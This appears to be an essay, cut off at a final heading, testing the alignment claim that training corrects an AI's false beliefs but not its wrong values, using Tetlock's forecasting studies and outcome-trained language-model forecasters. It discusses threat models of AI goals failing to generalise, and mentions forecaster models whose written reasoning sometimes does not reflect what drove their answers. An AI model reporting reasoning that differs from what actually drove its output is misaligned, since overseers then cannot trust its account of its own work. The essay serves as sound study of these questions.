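# Does reality correct beliefs that are hard to check? A test of the claimed asymmetry between beliefs and values

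## The claim that reality corrects beliefs but not values, and the objection to it

The belief–value asymmetry is a claim from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. According to the claim, reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong values. An AI that expects the wrong things to happen will discover its errors when they don't happen, but an AI that wants the wrong things can be right about everything and still want them. One well-known argument for pessimism about advanced AI relies heavily on this claim. According to that argument, future systems will become extremely capable without coming to care about what people care about.

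The claim doesn't fit some beliefs well, such as beliefs about whether a given military alliance will survive to 2050, why prices rose in a given year, or whether a war would have broken out under a different president. These are questions of fact, but a wrong answer to any of them can go uncorrected for decades or forever. If training leaves such beliefs as they are, then whether it corrects something may depend mostly on how easy that thing is to check, and little on whether it is a belief or a value.

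### How training corrects a disposition

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the model processes text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. Its error is measured by the prediction loss, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the fragment that actually came next. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions of fragments.

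Later stages use reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer or carries out a task, the result gets a score (the reward), and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as an answer key or tests that the code must pass. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Where no such check exists, developers use a stand-in grader, a human or AI judge whose approval serves as the reward.

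Both stages act on outputs and don't directly edit beliefs or goals. Call any lasting tendency that training can shape, whether to believe something or to pursue something, a disposition. Training therefore corrects a disposition only if the disposition affects some output and that output scores worse than the alternatives.

A forecast shows how reality can correct a belief, because it can be scored against what happens. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the event fails to happen. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Had the event happened, it would have scored 0.09. Lower is better. If the real chance of the event is q, a forecaster who says p scores, on average, (p − q)² + q(1 − q).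 The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best average score over many forecasts by reporting the real chances.

An outcome can show that a prediction was wrong, but it can't show that a goal is wrong. For example, if an AI wants a company's share price to be as high as possible, whatever else happens, every rise and fall of the price is evidence about what moves share prices, but none of it is evidence against wanting the price to rise. A goal can fall short only of some further standard, such as what the developers hoped for, and someone has to supply that standard in training. Developers do supply one, and their graders can penalize bad conduct as readily as bad arithmetic.

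In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that people wrote. If a thousand articles repeat the same mistaken account of a recession, the model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake. Prediction loss is an excellent test of beliefs about what people write, but it tests beliefs about recessions only to the extent that the writers had a verdict to rely on, meaning an event or measurement that shows whether a belief or action was right.

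### "Reality hits back"

The best-known version of the asymmetry is point 21 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that there is something like a single answer to questions such as what the environment is really like and how one finds out, and that even a simple training process will push a system towards it. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." Faults in how the system forms beliefs also show up as prediction loss, and gradient descent corrects them. For goals, by contrast, "there are unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints". A fixpoint here is a set of goals that an agent would choose to keep after thinking the matter over, and a great many different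 sets would qualify.

Yudkowsky accepts that training changes how an AI behaves, but he worries that a system could satisfy the loss function on the cases it meets in training and go badly wrong on a wider range of cases. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for reproductive success, yet their descendants, whose abilities generalised far enough to land people on the Moon, also invented contraception.

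The Moon landings are a single case, as critics of the analogy point out, but they do show human abilities carrying over into a field where selection had never tested them. Nobody's ancestors left more children by being good at rocketry, yet people turned out to be good at it. From the start, though, mistakes in rocketry showed quickly, because a bad design blew up on the pad. The landings are therefore good evidence about other new fields where mistakes show quickly, but much weaker evidence about fields where they hardly show.

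The other common wording, that reality "bites back" at false beliefs and not at wrong preferences, comes from an argument over GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett observed that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person and usually did what users meant. He took this as evidence that one part of the alignment problem, specifying what people value, was easier than MIRI had suggested. He did not argue that GPT-4 cared about human values. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #33*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger both replied at length, and MIRI's response was that Barnett had misread them and that their case had never depended on machines failing to understand people. Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, has elsewhere quoted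 an early MIRI research paper warning that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them.

An AI's opinion about what people approve of is a belief. If it is wrong, the AI will make wrong predictions about what people will say and do, and training can correct the opinion. The asymmetry concerns whether the AI is motivated by what it knows about people, which is a separate question.

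### The shared-reasoning argument

MIRI's side of the debate argued that beliefs should become accurate in every subject, including beliefs that nobody tests individually. It takes good reasoning to learn economics from data, and the same is true of astrophysics, biochemistry and human psychology, including morality. A flaw in reasoning serious enough to block progress in one of these subjects will probably cause large errors in the others too. Training will correct the flaw in at least one subject, and the correction will carry over to the others.

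In the macroeconomics example, someone who wanted an AI with a superb picture of the world economy would give it some basic knowledge and the ability to draw inferences, look for information and make predictions, then leave it to work out the state of the economy for itself. They would not drill it on a long list of macroeconomic facts. Fairly simple inputs would produce a very complicated result. Human brains arose in much the same way, since evolution did not build in the facts that people would need.

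Values have no such shortcut. Suppose developers wanted an AI to aim for a particular, complicated state of the economy. Good reasoning and a few basic facts would let the AI work out how to bring that state about, but would give it no reason to want it. An AI that cares less about human welfare need not be any worse at predicting the motion of stars. On this view, a system with half the abilities it needs has every reason to acquire the rest, but having half a set of good values doesn't lead a system to acquire the other half. The complexity of human values makes the problem worse, because developers have to put in every part deliberately, while a complicated picture of the world can develop from a simple start.

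A newer essay from the AI company Goodfire, *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* (2026), restates the argument in terms of loss. General ability lowers almost any loss, so almost any training task will improve it, including tasks that the developers botched. If engineers mean to train a model on weather records and load Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will do worse on weather than they hoped and will still know more than before. Alignment has no such tolerance for mistakes, because a slightly wrong signal trains a slightly wrong goal. (The essay adds that a capable system repairs its own errors of reasoning as it pursues its goals, with no trainer involved, and has no comparable reason to repair the goals.)

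This is a strong argument, and it accounts for a good deal of what language models can do. Developers never wrote a separate training task for most of the questions that models now answer well. But the argument assumes that false beliefs come from general defects in reasoning. If a false belief about the economy results from such a defect, the defect will cause errors elsewhere too, and training will find it. But a false belief can also have a local source, such as a slanted set of texts, a bad starting assumption, or a theory that was fashionable among people who wrote on the subject. Many excellent physicists hold foolish political opinions, and their physics does not suffer. A local error causes no mistakes outside its own field, so if answers within the field can't be checked, nothing in training corrects it.

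The choice of example hides this a little. Statistical agencies measure and publish the *state* of the economy every month or quarter, and a model with a poor picture of it will soon make bad predictions. But economists with the same data and similar training have disagreed for generations about what *drives* the economy.

### Two different claims

Point 21 mixes two claims, and one could be true even if the other is false. The first is that the training procedures developers use correct an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong values. This is an empirical claim about prediction loss, rewards and graders, and researchers can test it on existing systems. The second is that any sufficiently capable mind, however it came to be, would arrive at roughly the same beliefs about the world, while its values could be almost anything.

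Nate Soares, also of MIRI, illustrated the second claim in 2022 by describing good capabilities as something like an "attractor well", which draws in systems from many different starting points. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, he argued, because a simple logical structure underlies them all, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie particular facts about counting apples. But the system's goal is a free parameter, and no comparable well draws it towards what people would like it to be. Soares expects this to matter most when an AI becomes able to work far outside the conditions of its training. He predicts that its abilities will then carry over but its good behaviour will not.

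The second claim needs some account of how a mind would correct beliefs that are never tested against the world. Steven Byrnes, who reviewed this debate in *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025), offers one in the discussion beneath his essay. He says people have a general power of discernment, meaning that they can tell whether ideas on any subject are coherent and reject those that aren't. He expects future AI to do this in economics and philosophy as well as in mathematics. If he is right, a capable mind can improve its opinions even on questions where the world provides no test. But coherence is a weaker test than prediction, because two incompatible accounts of the same economic depression can both be coherent.

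Evidence for one of the two claims need not be evidence for the other. Training might leave an AI's theory of inflation unchanged, while a far more capable mind could work out the right theory from the surviving price records. In that case, the claim about training fails for that belief, but the claim about minds survives. Similarly, developers can train a model to stop insulting people, so training corrects at least some of what a model tends to do, but it may still be true that intelligence alone doesn't lead a mind to politeness. Tests on existing models bear mostly on the claim about training. The claim about minds is harder to test, and is itself an example of a belief that has not yet been confirmed or refuted.

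### The objection from the cost of checking

The objection to the asymmetry accepts most of the above but questions whether the line falls between beliefs and values. Training corrects what it can score. Many beliefs are easy to score and many values are not, so a difference in ease of scoring can look like a difference between facts and values. Hard-to-verify beliefs help test which difference matters. They are true or false like any other belief about the world, but the verdict on them comes late, rarely, ambiguously or never. If training leaves these uncorrected too, then the difficulty of checking, meaning the time, money and expertise it takes to get one trustworthy verdict, predicts what training corrects better than the distinction between facts and values does.

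Yudkowsky worries that a goal can fit every case in training and fail on a wider range of cases. Beliefs that are hard to check have almost the same problem, because they can fit every case in training and still be wrong about the cases that training never reaches.

The clearest general statement that checkability governs what developers can train comes from someone with no stake in this dispute. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), is concerned with a different asymmetry, the one between solving a task and checking the solution. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. A novel diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, takes moments to propose and years to check. From cases like these Wei draws what he calls verifier's law, on which the ease of training an AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He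 breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Solutions to the same problem can be ranked by how good they are, and not merely sorted into right and wrong.

When these conditions hold, Wei argues, a network can take many training steps and get a lot of information from each. The conditions also show how a factual belief can be hard to verify. A forecast about the year 2050, for example, meets three of the five. In 2050 everyone will probably agree on whether the event happened, one afternoon will be enough to check a thousand such forecasts, and the Brier score will rank them. But the forecast fails the second condition, because nobody can check it for more than twenty years, and it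 does poorly on the fourth, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability of, say, 0.7 was sensible.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have set for it, and that those benchmarks were easy to check. By his own account, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have been unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed, and it supports the half of the law about easy checking far better than the half about difficult checking. "Proportional" is also a figure of speech, since Wei measures neither quantity. He does observe that preparation done once can make every later check easy. An answer key lets anybody mark a hard mathematics problem, and a good set of tests does the same for code.

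Wei does not discuss values, but his conditions apply equally to tasks that call for true beliefs and tasks that call for good conduct. This helps the objection but does not refute the asymmetry. Verifier's law and the shared-reasoning argument could both be right, because the law concerns what developers can train directly, while the argument concerns transfer, in which training on checked questions improves answers to unchecked ones. The objection succeeds only if transfer to hard-to-verify beliefs is weak, or no stronger than transfer from checked good conduct to unchecked good conduct.

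People who hold the asymmetry also accept that checking can be hard. Bensinger has written that checking an answer is easier than producing one only up to a point, and that checking looks especially difficult in alignment research. Whether a proposed method would keep an AI under control is a question of fact, so on his own view, reality does very little to correct at least one important class of beliefs.

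### Four ways a verdict can fail

Hard-to-verify beliefs are not all hard to verify for the same reason.

- The verdict can come late. By the time anyone knows whether an alliance has lasted until 2050, the model that made the forecast will be long out of use.
- It can be rare. A theory about what happens when a rising power overtakes the leading one has a few dozen cases to draw on, spread over several centuries.
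- It can be confounded. If a central bank raises interest rates while oil gets cheaper, and inflation then falls, the fall does not show which of the two was responsible.
- It can be counterfactual. Nobody will ever observe the summer of 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo.

When only a few cases can be checked, it is hard to tell which of two forecasters is better, even with a measure like the Brier score. Suppose each event in an independent series has a real chance of 0.7, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while the other always says 0.6. The first is better by an average of 0.01 per question. On any single question, the first is ahead by 0.07 if the event happens and behind by 0.13 if it does not. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice the size of the typical chance fluctuation only after roughly 340 resolved questions. The historical record offers a few dozen cases,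 which is too few, and they are neither independent nor much alike.

The two sides expect different things in each situation. The shared-reasoning argument is most plausible where verdicts come late, because forecasting next month and forecasting 2050 draw on many of the same skills, so a model that improves at the first should improve at the second. Someone who thinks the difficulty of checking is what matters would expect the gain to shrink as the horizon lengthens, because the slow changes that determine long-run outcomes are barely visible within a month. Where verdicts are rare, the asymmetry's defenders would expect a capable AI to borrow what it can from neighbouring subjects and remain suitably unsure. Their opponents would expect it to absorb whichever theory happened to prevail in its texts and among its graders, and to state that theory too confidently, because overconfidence isn't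 penalised when nobody scores the answers.

For beliefs about confounded causes, one test is whether models from different developers come to agree. If general reasoning corrects such beliefs, the models' accounts of what caused inflation to change should converge as they get better at mathematics, programming and short-range forecasting, even though nobody trained them on that question. If the difficulty of checking prevents this correction, the accounts should keep reflecting the opinions of the people who wrote the training text and graded the answers. Agreement alone would not show that reasoning had corrected the beliefs, because models that learn from the same articles can share the same mistake.

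Beliefs about counterfactuals are the most like values, because several answers are coherent and no future event will show which is right. Defenders of the asymmetry can reply that a claim about 1914 rests on general claims about alliances, mobilisation timetables and how governments behave in a crisis, some of which can be tested on other cases. Where the evidence doesn't favour any answer, an even probability may be the right one, and an AI that reports it has made no error for reality to correct. A hard-to-verify belief therefore counts against the asymmetry only if the AI holds it with a confidence that the evidence doesn't support, and training leaves that confidence in place. Goals have no obvious equivalent of "don't know", because an AI that must act will act on some goal even without evidence about which goal is right.

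## Experts' political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Lateness is the easiest to study of the four ways a verdict can fail, because a researcher can collect forecasts, wait, and score them. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has done this since the 1980s. Nobody has a 25-year-old forecast from a language model to score, so the best evidence on how well a capable mind forecasts decades ahead comes from people.

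### Tetlock's first study

For the research behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recruited some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved forecasting. They made about 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). On a typical question, the expert divided the probability among three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

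Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures how much higher a forecaster's probabilities are for things that happen than for things that don't. Someone who always states the long-run average frequency can have perfect calibration and no discrimination.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Experts forecasting in their own field did no better than experts from other fields. However, Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts did far better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates. Knowledge of politics helped up to roughly the level of an attentive newspaper reader, but hardly at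 all beyond that.

Gardner and Tetlock contrast these experts with weather forecasters, who make explicit predictions, find out quickly whether they were right, and are among the best calibrated of all professionals. Tomorrow's weather is easier to predict than next year's politics, but that can't fully explain the difference in calibration. Forecasters can stay calibrated even on an unpredictable question by giving a probability close to the base rate (how often such events usually happen), but many of Tetlock's experts didn't do that.

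Tetlock's 2005 study had almost no data on political forecasts more than a few years ahead, although people often cite it as proof that nobody can make them. Muehlhauser learned from Tetlock that "long-term" in the book usually meant three to five years, and that none of the 25-year forecasts had come due (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, 2019). Tetlock had written that accuracy declined toward chance five years out, but when Muehlhauser looked up the scores, he found that accuracy fell less between short-term and long-term forecasts than he had assumed.

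### Nuclear weapons and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 did the same for a similar list and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock picked topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Most forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

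The paper counts forecasters as experts if they had worked or published on the topic. The others were well-educated generalists. The table compares their average Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change, and the other always gives as its forecast the rate at which such changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

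| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| "no change" rule | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| frequency rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "no change" rule | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| frequency rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

These scores refute the strongest form of scepticism about long-range forecasts. Even at 25 years, experts and generalists both beat the two rules on both topics. Experts also kept their advantage over generalists on nuclear weapons. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea each a 71% to 75% chance of openly becoming nuclear powers within 25 years, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%. All three did so.

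*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, scored each group on how often its forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the change happened than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. As the forecasts extended from 5 to 25 years ahead, experts' scores on nuclear questions fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On border questions, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

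Tetlock and colleagues adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that expertise helped with forecasts of nuclear proliferation, but not of border changes, because proliferation has more regular causes. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists can assess each one. Borders change for various local reasons, and few people know the politics of Quebec, Kurdistan and the Horn of Africa equally well. This explanation helps the shared-reasoning argument, because it implies that a forecaster who understands the causes can be right about events decades away. It also limits the argument to subjects with regular causes that someone has been able to learn. Much of what a proliferation expert knows about reactors and enrichment comes from engineering, where mistakes show quickly.

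The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, and the analysis counts Pakistan and North Korea twice because both groups of forecasters judged them. The statistical tests also treat the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for one country as separate observations, although a single nuclear test can settle all three.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Proliferation experts gave lower figures than generalists for the first 10 years (5% against 13%) and the first 25 (11% against 18%), and they scored better because no nuclear weapon was used in combat. For 50 and 100 years, the two groups gave almost identical answers, around 30% and 40%, so trusting the group with the better record would barely change the long-run estimates.

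Forecasters' general theories of nuclear deterrence were more closely tied to their forecasts at longer horizons. Those who thought deterrence robust gave lower chances of nuclear war, and the correlation strengthened steadily from −0.55 at 10 years to −0.77 at 100. Some of that increase may come from the answer sheet, which allowed only steps of ten percentage points and so bunched most short-range answers near zero. But the increase is also what one would expect if forecasters rely more on theory when they have less evidence.

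### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, tried to find out whether argument could help correct forecasts before their outcomes were known. It brought together 169 people for four months. Some were experts on nuclear war, pandemics, AI or other threats. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods. They estimated the risks, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading one another.

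In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, with the widest gap on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more when a bad score was less likely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

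Several participants offered more mundane explanations in comments below the announcement. They blamed the format, which involved long written threads, slow replies, and anonymous teammates whose notes were hard to follow. One of them also thought team loyalties had made people stubborn.

A passage from the full report, quoted there by another reader, is a bigger problem for the shared-reasoning argument. The participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If the two groups expect much the same from the next few years, what happens in those years can't do much to show which group is right about 2100.

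By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and FRI compared the groups in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall but erred on different questions. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and the experts' median forecast was further off. The average participant easily beat a sample of the educated public but didn't beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend.

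FRI then checked whether people who had been more accurate on the resolved short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

That result can't show that short-run skill fails to carry over to long-run questions, because nobody yet knows which long-run estimates are accurate. With only 38 questions, luck also makes up a good part of anyone's score, which weakens any real correlation. Still, if the skill that helps with short-run questions also moved people towards the right answer about 2100, the more accurate forecasters' estimates should differ from the others' in a consistent direction. Forecasting Research Institute staff have seen no such difference so far. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.

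As a substitute for the missing outcomes, FRI also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. But this score tests beliefs about other people, which can be checked as soon as those people answer. A group could become excellent at predicting one another's forecasts while sharing the same mistake about extinction.

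In a survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. This suggests that people can hold untested beliefs very loosely. In a comment beneath the announcement, a member of FRI's staff thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, but the team had not tested them.

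### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 3%. That threefold difference matters a lot to someone planning for a nuclear attack. How many outcomes would we need to tell which forecaster is better?

If the event doesn't happen, the first forecaster scores 0.01² = 0.0001 and the second 0.03² = 0.0009, so the first gains 0.0008. If it does happen, they score 0.9801 and 0.9409, and the first loses 0.0392. On average the better forecaster gains

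0.99 × 0.0008 − 0.01 × 0.0392 = 0.0004 per question.

This average gain is small compared with the variation due to chance. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.004, which is ten times the average gain. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.004/√*n*. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the expected gain reaches that threshold at about 380 questions. With that many questions, the measured difference would still fall short about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching the threshold requires nearly 780 questions.

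More generally, if one forecaster states the true chance *q* and the other is off by *d*, detecting the error takes about 15.4 × *q*(1 − *q*)/*d*² questions, so halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed.

With fewer questions, the worse forecaster can easily score better. A single event cancels the lead the better forecaster gains over 49 questions without one. Over 40 questions, the number of border disputes in Tetlock's list, there is a 33% chance of at least one event, which is enough for the forecaster who said 3% to score better.

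For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring, which penalizes people very heavily for dismissing something that then happens. That may be a good incentive, but it doesn't shorten the wait in this example, because the same calculation with logarithmic scores gives about 560 questions.

If each question takes 25 years to resolve and a researcher can think of only 40 good ones at a time, 380 questions take almost 240 years. Asking all 380 at once would cut this to 25 years, provided the outcomes were independent, but outcomes in world politics seldom are. For example, India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistan followed the same year.

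Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation *r*, then *n* questions carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Even if *r* is only 0.01, the 380 questions are equivalent to about 79 independent ones. At that correlation, when one of these events happens, the chance of any other given one rises from 1% to 2%. No number of questions about the same quarter-century would be enough, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 100. It would take about four such periods, or a century, even if each period were independent of the one before.

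Tetlock's data could not have separated these two forecasters. His scale went up in steps of 0.1, with instructions to round down anything nearer to zero, so 1% and 3% both became zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers.

### Slow correction or no correction?

A defender of the belief–value asymmetry can accept all these numbers and reply that long-range forecasts do get corrected, only slowly. By 2022 anyone could look up whether North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb, and forecasters who had ruled it out were wrong by a standard that no trainer had to supply. No such result would ever show that a goal is bad, however long anyone waited. On this view, a mind that lived for centuries and kept careful score of its forecasts would end up with more accurate beliefs about borders.

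This largely works as a defence of the claim about what capable minds converge on, with one exception. Outcomes show whether an event happened, but many important beliefs are about how likely it was. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or almost zero. If it was 5% throughout, the chance of avoiding one for all 25 years was still 28%. Those years happened only once, and waiting longer only adds evidence about later years.

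Feedback on 25-year forecasts comes so slowly that people get almost none within a working life. Someone who makes such forecasts at 30 learns how they turned out at 55 and learns the results of a second round at 80, which leaves one round of usable feedback during a career.

People also fail to use much of the feedback they get. In the 2005 study, Tetlock calculated how far experts should have changed their minds after an outcome, given the odds they had stated beforehand. He distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who draw on many small ones. After a wrong forecast, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribed and hedgehogs by only 19%. Hedgehogs tended to say that they had been nearly right, or right but too early. After a correct forecast, the figures were 60% for foxes and 80% for hedgehogs, according to LeCompte's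 review of *Expert Political Judgment*.

An AI in training has an advantage here, because neither excuses nor embarrassment reduces the adjustments that gradient descent makes after an error. If training uses the outcome of a forecast, a model could well learn more from it than Tetlock's hedgehogs did.

But training can reward a forecast for being correct only after the outcome is known, and a training run usually lasts weeks or months. A run that ends in 2027 can't reward a forecast about 2050 this way. Later models will benefit, as defenders can point out, because by 2050 the training text will record which alliances survived. That doesn't help anyone who has to decide in 2027 whether to rely on a model's opinion about 2050.

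Developers could also train on old questions whose answers are known, such as those from 1988 and 1997. But a model trained on recent text may answer a question about North Korea correctly by recalling the outcome rather than predicting it. Restricting the training text to before 1997 would solve that problem, but the outcomes would still be correlated, because every resolved question comes from the same few decades of history and more computing power can't add to them.

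The remaining possibility is that skill on questions that resolve within weeks transfers to questions that take decades. Evidence from human forecasters gives some reason to expect this. According to LeCompte, people in the 2005 study who did better on short-term questions also did better on long-term ones and on questions outside their own subjects. The nuclear experts' early lead lasted 25 years. But the border experts had no early lead, and the best short-range forecasters still disagree with one another about the largest risks.

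## AI forecasters trained on questions that resolve quickly

AI allows a cleaner test of that possibility than people do. Nobody can correct a political scientist on five thousand forecasts in a few days and then check how their other opinions changed, but developers can do roughly that with a language model. If the shared-reasoning argument is right, a model that learns from outcomes a few weeks away should also get better at questions about 2050.

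### Training on outcomes

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with news events in place of an answer key. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe a typical version:

1. Software collects news published up to a cutoff date and writes a yes-or-no question about something that should happen, or fail to happen, soon afterwards.
2. The model reads the question and some articles from before the cutoff. The event must also postdate the model's original training text, or the model might simply remember it.
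3. The model writes several separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability.
4. A second model, which can read later news but never sees the forecasts, looks up what happened.
5. Each forecast earns a reward that depends on how close it came to the outcome, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring reasoning more likely.

When the reward is based on the Brier score, each forecast receives 1 minus its score. Suppose the model produces four forecasts for one question, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their rewards are 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, an average of 0.70. The algorithm subtracts that average, leaving −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning behind the last two forecasts more likely. A single question can easily shift the parameters the wrong way, because unlikely events do happen, but over thousands of questions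 these errors mostly cancel.

Turtel and colleagues used a logarithmic reward, which is also highest on average when the model gives its honest probabilities. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 others that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. After training, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its average calibration error fell by half. A model from the same family, seven times as large but without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211.

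In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had the model search for its own evidence, with filters to block anything published after the cutoff. They used questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet on events, and hid the market price. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254, slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 but slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The questions were difficult by design, since the researchers kept only those to which the market gave a chance between 10% and 90%, but the market price still scored 0.189. Training helped more with calibration, reducing the error from 0.185 to 0.128.

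Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. Many of their questions have more than two possible answers, and their score adds up the squared gaps for every answer, so the numbers run higher. On 230 later events, the model's score fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

| | Turtel and colleagues | Afifi and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
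|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 5,120 | 2,113 | 1,028 |
| Time from forecast to outcome | days to several weeks | 7 to 90 days | days to weeks |
| Score after training | 0.179 | 0.254 | 0.626 |
| Best untrained rival in the same test | 0.211 | 0.256 | 0.624 |
| Equal probability on every answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.771 |

Ye and colleagues also traced the source of their gain by giving different models the same articles. With the same evidence, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. The articles that the trained model had found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into sensible probabilities. The trained model also led by 0.035 when neither model had any articles, which suggests that it had learned something general about how often the events in such questions happen.

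Even with a true outcome and a sound scoring rule, training can push a forecast the wrong way. Many versions of the algorithm divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation, to keep the updates a similar size, and Ye and colleagues prove that this can teach the model the wrong probability. For Brier rewards the reason is short. If the event's real chance is q and the forecasts cluster around p, the average push on p is proportional to

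q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p,

which is zero when the forecast is right. But the spread of rewards within a group is proportional to 1 − p when the event happens and to p when it doesn't. Dividing each term by its own spread leaves q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, and p has dropped out. If the real chance is 0.8, the push stays positive however high the forecast already is, and the model drifts towards certainty. Models that Ye and colleagues trained in this way did become overconfident, though they picked the right answer about as often as the others.

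The shared-reasoning argument assumes that training improves the model's reasoning, which may not be true. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster, a family of outcome-trained models. When they forced a model to answer before it had written any reasoning, it mostly gave the same answer, with the same confidence, as it would have after writing the reasoning out. Writing it out improved accuracy only a little. When they removed an article that had strongly influenced a forecast, in 23% of cases the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. Training may mainly sharpen a quick sense of what kind of question the model faces and how such questions usually turn out, which would transfer well to other news questions but badly to questions about 2050. However, a model can also draw inferences before it writes anything,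 so these results don't rule out reasoning.

### AI and the superforecasters

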